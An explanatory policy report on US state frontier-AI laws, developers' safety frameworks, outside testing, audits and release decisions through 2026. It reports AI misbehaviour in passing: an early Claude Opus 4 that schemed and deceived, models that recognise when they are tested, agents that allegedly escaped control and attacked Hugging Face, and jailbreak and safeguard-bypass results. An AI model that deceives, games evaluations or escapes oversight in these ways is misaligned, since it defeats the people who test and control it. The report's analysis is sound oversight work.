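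On November 10 Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had now met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. METR noted that it could not pass on some of the forecasts because of Anthropic's redactions, so the public cannot fully check a decision based on them.

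Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to an outside review of any risk report that covers such models and has significant redactions. It also brings forward plans such as keeping logs of all critical AI development. The company must delay further work only in narrow circumstances, described below.

Developers who judge their own models can also choose caution. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities. It had rated its earlier models no higher than "High". OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence that it was, because tests could not rule it out. No statute required OpenAI to reach these conclusions, and no public authority had to agree.

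### What the state laws require, and what they permit

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its thresholds, explain how it applies safeguards and reviews them before release, and follow its own framework. The developer must also review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, and a justification for it, within 30 days. The New York and Illinois laws impose the same basic duties.

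None of the three laws sets a minimum standard, so a developer could lawfully classify a model as dangerous only if it can design, make and release a weapon without human help. The developer would have to publish that threshold, and critics could object to it, but no agency could reject it for being too lenient.

A developer may also weaken a good framework. Suppose that on March 1 a new model from Alder, the invented company with $600 million in revenue, reaches the threshold at which Alder's framework requires filters on biological questions. On March 3 Alder raises the threshold, and on March 5 it releases the model without the filters. On April 2, thirty days after the change, it publishes the new text and explains that rivals offer similar models. Alder seems to have complied with the wording of SB 53, as long as it said nothing misleading. An attorney general could argue that Alder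 had to follow the old text until it published the new one, and a court might agree.

Anthropic has a stricter rule for its own policy and publishes each new version on or before the day it takes effect. OpenAI's framework allows the full 30 days for material changes.

The legal duty also covers fewer promises than it may seem. Anthropic wrote before SB 53 took effect that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning safety commitments. But its document under that law is its *Frontier Compliance Framework*, and Anthropic says the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI likewise keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from its legal document. Both companies say their voluntary policies can go beyond what the law requires. The separation also lets them revise a voluntary promise without triggering SB 53's rule on changes, although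 the law still forbids misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

A duty to keep promises may even encourage companies to promise less, because a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists how detailed the frameworks should be as one of the choices California faces as it implements the law. If the state accepts general descriptions, the duty to follow them will do little to constrain companies.

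Opinions differ on whether publication is enough. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology. Tran's *Governing Frontier AI* (2025) says that SB 53 compels disclosure from companies that had disclosed little, and mentions criticism of xAI for opaque safety testing. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient" when companies themselves report rising biological risks and cyberattacks using their models. Publication lets outsiders compare frameworks and notice changes, but it does not help if every developer publishes a weak framework.

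### How developers have changed their frameworks

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists conditions for such a change, and OpenAI would judge whether it had met them. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

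Anthropic went further with its policy rewrite of February 24, 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first policy, from 2023, had promised to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels". The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the demanding safeguards are now recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

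Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable models, it will hold them back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. In a close race where at least one competitor is careless, Anthropic may pause but has not promised to. If its case for going ahead relies heavily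 on the risks that other companies already pose, the board and the Trust must approve the risk report.

On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". That seems right, because the earlier promise was meant to hold even when keeping it hurt the company. Anthropic's argument is still serious, since a pause by one company may achieve little if a careless rival takes its place. But every company can make the same argument. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival has lowered its own, and Anthropic need not pause if its rivals are still going ahead, so each can cite the other while the total risk rises.

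Anthropic similarly concludes in the policy that the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic's own executives make that decision.

Smaller revisions can matter too:

- In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. It explained that the promise added unnecessary complexity. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to the change two months later, when the company released Claude Opus 4.
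- In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel biological weapons. The old version concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert support, and the new one asks whether a model could replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic described this as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Zvi objected that the new wording leaves out other ways in which a model could help.
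- In July 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research again. If AI tools speed up research while other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays constant, the threshold is not met. Anthropic admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Other changes tightened the policy. The 2026 rewrite introduced risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. This requirement produced the August report that METR challenged. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers.

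### Penalties, and the first disputes

The maximum penalty for breaking a framework is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the lowest revenue at which these penalties apply, and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion. Fines for several violations would add up, but a fine on this scale is unlikely to outweigh the profit from releasing a major model a month earlier.

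The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

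OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said that the wording of its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous and that it required the extra safeguards only for models that can also work independently over long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but conceded that it had no definitive test of that ability and relied on proxies. It had explained this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model.

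Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If the case went to court, a judge might also have to decide whether the disputed sentence was legally binding, because OpenAI now designates a different document as its framework under SB 53.

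In a 2024 review of the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush.

A more serious disclosure came in August 2026, when The Next Web reported that Anthropic had run 133 million contractor chats over eleven months without its filters against biological weapons. This may not have broken the policy, which allows exemptions for trusted users, but it shows how much a safeguard's protection can depend on the exemptions a developer grants.

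California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing in July. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI maintains that it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

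These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The complaint's title page cites California's much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and does not mention SB 53. No penalty against any developer under SB 53 had been publicly reported by early December 2026. Bonta may have chosen the older laws partly because the state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, and SB 53 provides only for fines.

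## Choosing what to test and who may check

A capability threshold takes effect only when a test shows that a model has reached it, and the developer usually designs the test too. The developer chooses which harms to test for, which version of the model to use, how much time and computing power to spend, and which outsiders to invite. Any of these choices can change whether the model looks safe or dangerous.

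### Which harms, and which version of the model

Most developers test for the harms named in their frameworks. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring qualified third parties to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an AI auditing bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the proposal. Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has also covered harmful manipulation, which is not on Amodei's list, so a model could pass tests for all four dangers and still be unusually good at swaying voters.

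The exact task matters too, because a model's score on multiple-choice questions about viruses may not predict how well it can help someone work out why an experiment failed.

Developers save many versions of a model during training. Testing an early one leaves time to fix problems, but the results may not hold for the version customers get. In 2025 Apollo Research, a London organization that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4. That version schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it, even inside the company. In its system card, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic attributed much of the behavior to a training problem that it believed it had largely fixed. It released a later version that May. Readers had to rely on Anthropic's own tests for evidence that the fix had worked.

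Testers can also examine a model with or without its safeguards. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 dangerous questions with its filters off, but only two with them on. An ordinary user could get those two answers, while someone who stole the weights or found a way past the filters could get all 90. If the developer publishes only the 2% score, readers can't tell whether the model is unable to answer the other questions or the filters are blocking its answers.

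The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had unusually deep access when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025. According to OpenAI's account that September, the institute could use versions of the models trained not to refuse requests, and could read the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attack using them worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Outsiders limited to the public product would probably have found fewer of these problems. But even with deep access, testers cannot tell how many weaknesses remain from the ones they found and the developer fixed.

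### Time, computing power and effort

Suppose a certain kind of request gets past a model's safeguards once in every 1,000 attempts. A team that makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing this (1 − 0.999^100), and a team that makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance. After release, millions of users may try. A developer's statement that its testers found nothing therefore means little without the number of attempts.

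Allowing a model repeated attempts also raises its measured ability. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, it has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. The 65% figure is the relevant one for a hacker, who can see immediately whether an attack has worked. A novice who can't tell a correct laboratory procedure from a wrong one can't pick out the successful attempt, so their chance of success is closer to 10%.

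Testers must also draw out what the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. They can give it tools, write better instructions, let it reason for longer, or retrain it slightly on similar tasks. Without this, a capable model can look weak. Anthropic admitted leaving out some basic elicitation techniques in an early round of its tests.

OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5 for testing about four weeks before releasing the model in August 2025. METR could read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. METR estimated that GPT-5 could succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, by copying itself and operating on its own, or by sabotaging its developer's work. That conclusion relied partly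 on OpenAI's answers, which METR could not check for itself. The model's reasoning also showed that it sometimes recognized that METR was testing it.

METR had less to work with when it tested o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. It reported that it had tested the model in a relatively short time, with only simple software to help the model use tools, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days for some safety tests, compared with months for earlier models. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient, and its head of safety systems said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation shortens tests that a computer can run unattended, but it is less help to an outside team that is still learning how to get the best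 work out of a new model.

Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it ran out of time. It received one version on January 24, 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo saw no egregious misbehavior in its first trials, but the model said so often that it was being tested that its good behavior proved little. Better experiments would have taken considerable time to build. California's SB 53, which was already in force, did not require Anthropic to wait for a formal assessment.

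### Which outsiders get in, and what they may publish

Before release, outsiders can test a model only if the developer gives them access, and the developer sets the terms. METR worked on GPT-5 under a non-disclosure agreement, and it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. Readers can't check whether OpenAI removed anything important, though they have no reason to assume it did. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, it also could not share some of the forecasts it had read.

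Even without such a clause, a tester that hopes to see the next model has a reason to word its criticism gently.

Anthropic has proposed that legislators adopt rules that would remove part of this problem. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that independent evaluators would get the developer's most capable models and an unredacted copy of its latest risk report, and the developer would have to answer their reasonable questions. The evaluators would publish a review stating whether they disagreed with the developer's main claims and whether its redactions were appropriate. They could not disclose trade secrets, such as a model's size or design, but could otherwise publish their concerns, including any about the developer's conduct during the review. None of the three state laws gives evaluators these rights.

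Nobody needs permission to test a model whose weights are public. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it had run on its own machines. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. But such tests usually come too late to influence the decision to publish the weights.

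### What the state laws ask about outside testing

All three statutes require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. Developers must also state, when they release a model, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. Latham & Watkins calls the first requirement "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate".

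A large developer could therefore satisfy this part of all three laws by writing in its framework that it invites outside testers when it considers them useful, inviting nobody, and reporting at release that no outsiders took part. If it promises in the framework that outsiders will test every new model, it has to keep that promise.

The statutes also do not specify how long outsiders must have access, which version they should see, whether they may test it without safeguards, or what they may publish. Two developers could each report that two outside groups had tested a model, even if one gave the groups a month with an unrestricted version and the other gave them a weekend with the public chatbot. Developers may disclose more in New York, because its act requires the framework to describe these matters "in detail". The state's new office could also require developers to report the dates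 and terms of access.

In the text of the act published by the New York State Senate, a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party mainly for evaluation. The developer can therefore bring in testers months before release without first publishing the report required at release.

### Whether New York requires an audit

Published accounts contradict each other on what audits New York's law requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual independent audit among the duties of large developers. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* mentions a single audit once a developer is large enough. MultiState and Latham & Watkins both report that New York requires no audits.

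The statute's text supports the accounts by MultiState and Latham & Watkins. Governor Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten act does not require developers to hire an auditor, either once or every year. It mentions outside evaluators only in the two descriptions explained above. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote its alert in December 2025, three months before the change, and the audit it describes resembles the one in the bill as first introduced. The final text does not include the single audit that PYMNTS mentions.

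### The Illinois audit, step by step

Illinois is the only one of the three states to go further, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes its law as part of a shift from transparency to verification. The accounts by Latham & Watkins and by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, agree on how the audit will work:

1. From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year. A company that becomes large later has 90 days from the date it first qualifies.
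2. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.
3. The developer gives the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. To protect its secrets, it may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may forbid copying or even taking notes.
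4. The auditor follows generally accepted auditing standards and writes a report, which the lead auditor signs. The report must describe whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. Finally, it lists the people involved, any conflicts of interest, the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed.
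5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It sends a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and to the attorney general, and keeps the full text for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

A developer that skips the audit risks the same civil penalties as one that breaks its framework.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", which is misleading. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, and the Act contains no standard for how safe a model must be. Suppose Alder, the invented large developer, sets its biological weapons threshold at a model that can design, make and release a weapon without human help. It runs the tests it committed to in its framework, finds the model below the threshold, and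 publishes everything on time. The auditor can then report full compliance, even if the model could guide a novice through most of the work. A developer with a much safer model could get a worse report for publishing a change to its framework two months late.

The Act also gives the auditor a right to materials, but it is unclear whether this includes running the model. An annual audit will often come after the models it covers have been released, and a bad report does not oblige the developer to withdraw anything.

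Even so, the audit gives someone outside the company a legal right to read the unredacted record. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, it had access only to public documents. An auditor could have looked at the internal test results and how staff had interpreted the disputed rule before the release. If the auditor finds that a developer skipped a promised test, the attorney general will receive that finding and can sue.

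### California's recognized auditors

Governor Newsom signed two laws on auditing on September 9, 2026, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. Neither requires an AI developer to undergo an audit.

SB 813 creates state-recognized auditors called independent verification organizations. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for recognizing them and procedures for suspending them. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) gives May 1, 2027 as the date for the criteria. This earlier date may reflect a September 18 executive order in which Newsom told state agencies to carry out the two laws faster. He also asked in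 the order for recommendations on mandatory verification and on auditors placed inside companies.

Developers can choose whether to use these organizations. The main inducement is a clause that applies when someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system. It makes the fact that an audit took place under a recognized standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This inducement is probably weak, because a court might well consider an audit relevant without the clause. The clause also covers the fact of an audit rather than a good result, and a plaintiff could try to use a critical report against the developer that paid for it. An earlier version of the bill offered developers much more. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a recognized body had certified a model, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured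 person would have had to prove otherwise.

In the summer of 2026, the legislature also removed a state commission that was still in the bill in June. The commission would have written two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with the law and one for systems that go well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. Under the final law, the agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. California will decide who is qualified to assess a model and leave much of the choice of tests to those assessors.

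The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A group that tests a model for dangerous abilities without checking legal compliance appears to fall outside this definition, so it would not have to register.

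Registered auditors may not audit their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months, and nobody may negotiate for a job there while taking part in the audit. Their reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had, so a client that withholds documents risks having this on record. The agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register, though licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead. Registration involves little initial vetting. Applicants submit their contact details, any certifications, a short description of their services and an account of their procedures, and the state declares that it does not endorse anyone on the list.

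The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill that barred auditors from working for a company for a year after auditing it. The final law allows them to apply for a job there the day after the audit ends.

OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because the laws would create separate Californian rules while national and international standards were still developing.

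### The shortage of auditors and the client's fee

The California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that mandatory audits would stop companies from neglecting safety to keep up with their rivals, and would leave a record showing whether a company had taken reasonable care. Voluntary audits do this badly because the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to hire an auditor. In March 2024, Anthropic expected the law eventually to require some form of outside testing but thought it was not obvious what would work. By June 2026, it wanted such testing to be mandatory.

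Business groups reply that there is hardly anyone to do the audits. In a letter against AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other associations called the auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked common procedures, professional rules and the resources for complex audits. Latham & Watkins, which advises companies, expects few candidates in Illinois because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack experience of formal audits or the independence that the Act requires.

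The shortage of auditors is a real problem, but it is smaller for frontier models than for AI in general. The associations were writing about a bill that could affect auditors of systems used in hospitals, banks and many other places. METR lists only twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, so Illinois may need about a dozen audits a year. Its law also gives companies nearly 18 months from signing to find auditors. Audit firms, meanwhile, have little reason to train specialists for audits that no one has to buy. California legislators have repeatedly tried to require audits, but the Assembly committee counted several bills, including SB 53, that lost the requirement before they passed. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards, which the two new laws begin to supply. With those rules in place, the shortage is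 more a reason to start late and with few companies, as Illinois has done, than a reason to have no requirement.

The auditor's dependence on its client will be harder to fix. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, and SB 813 has the same rule for recognized organizations. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a more lenient one the next year. That threat is serious because there are only about a dozen possible clients, and an auditor with four of them would lose a quarter of its business if one left.

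In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues compared two ways of arranging pollution audits. Some factories chose and paid their own auditors, as before. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Auditors of AI developers must judge documents and procedures, and those judgments are harder to check than a reading from a chimney, so the temptation to please a client may be at least as strong.

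Anthropic's proposal includes government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that none depends on a single developer. Developers don't pay government testers, such as the UK institute, but these testers still need the developer's cooperation to see a model before release. Illinois and California leave the company under review to choose and pay its own auditor.

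## Releasing a model, to whom and with what safeguards

After testing, the developer decides whether to release the model, who may use it, and which safeguards to add. These choices depend on one another. A model that is too dangerous for the public may be safe enough for fifty vetted security teams, and a good filter may make it safe enough for everyone. Anthropic made all three choices for one family of models in 2026 and published its reasons.

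### What goes into the decision

Test results rarely settle how a model should be released. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so well on many of the most objective tests that those tests could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that this left it with methods that involve "more fundamental uncertainty", such as studying trends in performance and asking staff what the model did well or badly.

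The developer also has to decide how strict its safeguards should be. A filter that stops more dangerous requests usually blocks more harmless ones too. Suppose users send a million requests, 1,000 of them dangerous. A filter that stops 99% of the dangerous requests and 2% of the harmless ones lets 10 dangerous requests through and blocks about 20,000 harmless ones. If the developer tightens it to stop 99.9% of the dangerous requests and 5% of the harmless ones, it lets only one dangerous request through but blocks about 50,000 harmless ones. Whether preventing nine dangerous answers is worth blocking another 30,000 harmless requests depends on what people could do with those answers. No American statute sets this balance for frontier models.

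Commercial pressure can lead a developer to make safeguards stricter as well as looser. Customers dislike strict filters, which gives the developer a reason to loosen them. But a delayed model earns nothing, and a crude filter that blocks nearly everything about biology takes less time to build than one that can distinguish a vaccine researcher from a terrorist. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively in order to release the model "both safely and quickly".

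Rivals' releases also affect the decision. In April 2026 Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar hacking abilities before long, which made it more valuable to give defenders a head start. In June it defended Fable 5 partly by arguing that the model's safeguards made its risks comparable to those of models already on the market. That comparison helps in judging how much risk one more release adds, but not whether the existing level of risk is acceptable.

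### Who signs off at Anthropic and OpenAI

At Anthropic, specialists document what a model can do and colleagues comment on their findings. The Responsible Scaling Officer then decides how the model changes the company's assessment of risk, but a release involves more than this assessment. In its account of the Mythos Preview decision, Anthropic writes only that "we decided" to give the model to a small number of partners, and does not identify who made the final decision. Anthropic says outside testers' findings contributed to its decision to launch Fable 5.

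Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision to release a model. The internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders can reject it, and the board can reverse their decision. The Florida Attorney General alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies and deployment.

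When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it also accepted an unusual condition in its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware: a safety committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can halt a release. The attorneys general had influence because they supervise charities, and a developer that began as an ordinary company would not have needed their consent. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance, but not to give anyone a veto.

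### Mythos Preview: a release to selected organizations

During testing, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, in most cases without human guidance. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. This ability can help defenders repair software, but also help criminals break into it.

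On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview would go to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. It did not plan to make the model generally available, though it hoped eventually to offer models of the same class to everyone once it had better safeguards. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 organizations and reported that the early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

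The restriction gave defenders time, but it also let Anthropic decide whose software got early protection. A hospital or a small software company outside the program had no legal right to apply, and Anthropic did not have to explain a refusal. Project partners could reduce this unfairness by repairing widely used software, since everyone who runs that software benefits.

Anthropic's policy did not require the restriction. A footnote in the system card states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The company was therefore more cautious than it had promised to be. The policy also would not have stopped Anthropic from selling the model to everyone.

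### Fable 5: a general release with filters

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model, both with the same weights. Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with its safeguards against hacking lifted, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with new filters. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

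The filters are classifiers that screen for requests related to hacking, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. If a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the app notifies the user. Business customers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they have arranged for another model to answer.

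Anthropic reported that the filters reacted in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they affected some users far more than others. An accountant might never have noticed them. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model, so a biologist might hardly have been able to use Fable 5 for work.

Before the launch, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards for a range of dangerous tasks. They found none, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic released the model anyway, arguing that no developer can prevent every jailbreak and that the realistic aim is to make them slow and expensive enough that the company can catch them. It began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help catch them.

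Anthropic concluded that the underlying model fell below its threshold for novel biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up the work of well-resourced expert teams and materially raise their chances of success. Another company or a public agency could reasonably have delayed the release given the same evidence.

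After the launch, Anthropic continued to give some users more access than others. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners. In October, Anthropic opened a program with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

### No American law required either decision

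SB 53, the only one of the three state laws in force that spring, did not require Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview from the public, limit access to particular partners, or put filters on Fable 5.

Anthropic's legal document under SB 53 covers cyberattacks, so a general release of Mythos Preview without adequate safeguards might have broken a promise that California can enforce. But Anthropic wrote that promise and could have revised it. No federal agency had to approve either release. The European Commission has the power to withdraw a model from the EU market, and some bills in Congress would let the federal government block a release.

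### The federal order of June 2

A week before the Fable 5 launch, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. He had been due to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the industry, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The final text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a procedure that works roughly as follows:

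1. The agencies develop classified tests of a model's cyber abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.

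Each step that involves a developer is voluntary. The order sets a maximum of 30 days' access, so a developer that offers two days still meets its terms. The access period ends when the model is released to other trusted partners, which may come before the public release that some summaries, such as the law firm King & Spalding's, describe. If Anthropic had followed this procedure for Mythos Preview, the 30 days would have ended when its partners received the model, even if a general release was months away or never happened.

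The order does not provide for the government to object if the tests go badly. It covers only cyber abilities, so it would miss a model that is harmless to computers but very good at designing biological viruses. Because the tests are classified, outsiders have to take the results on trust and cannot tell whether the NSA has set its threshold too high. There is a good reason for the secrecy, since a published test could show criminals what to try.

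Under the White House's executive order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This is narrower than the prohibition on mandatory licensing that Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes. A later clause, which soon mattered, preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws.

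### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 launched, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. It used export controls, which let the government require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. The rules also treat giving such technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

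Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that weaker models on the market could do the same. It warned that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers.

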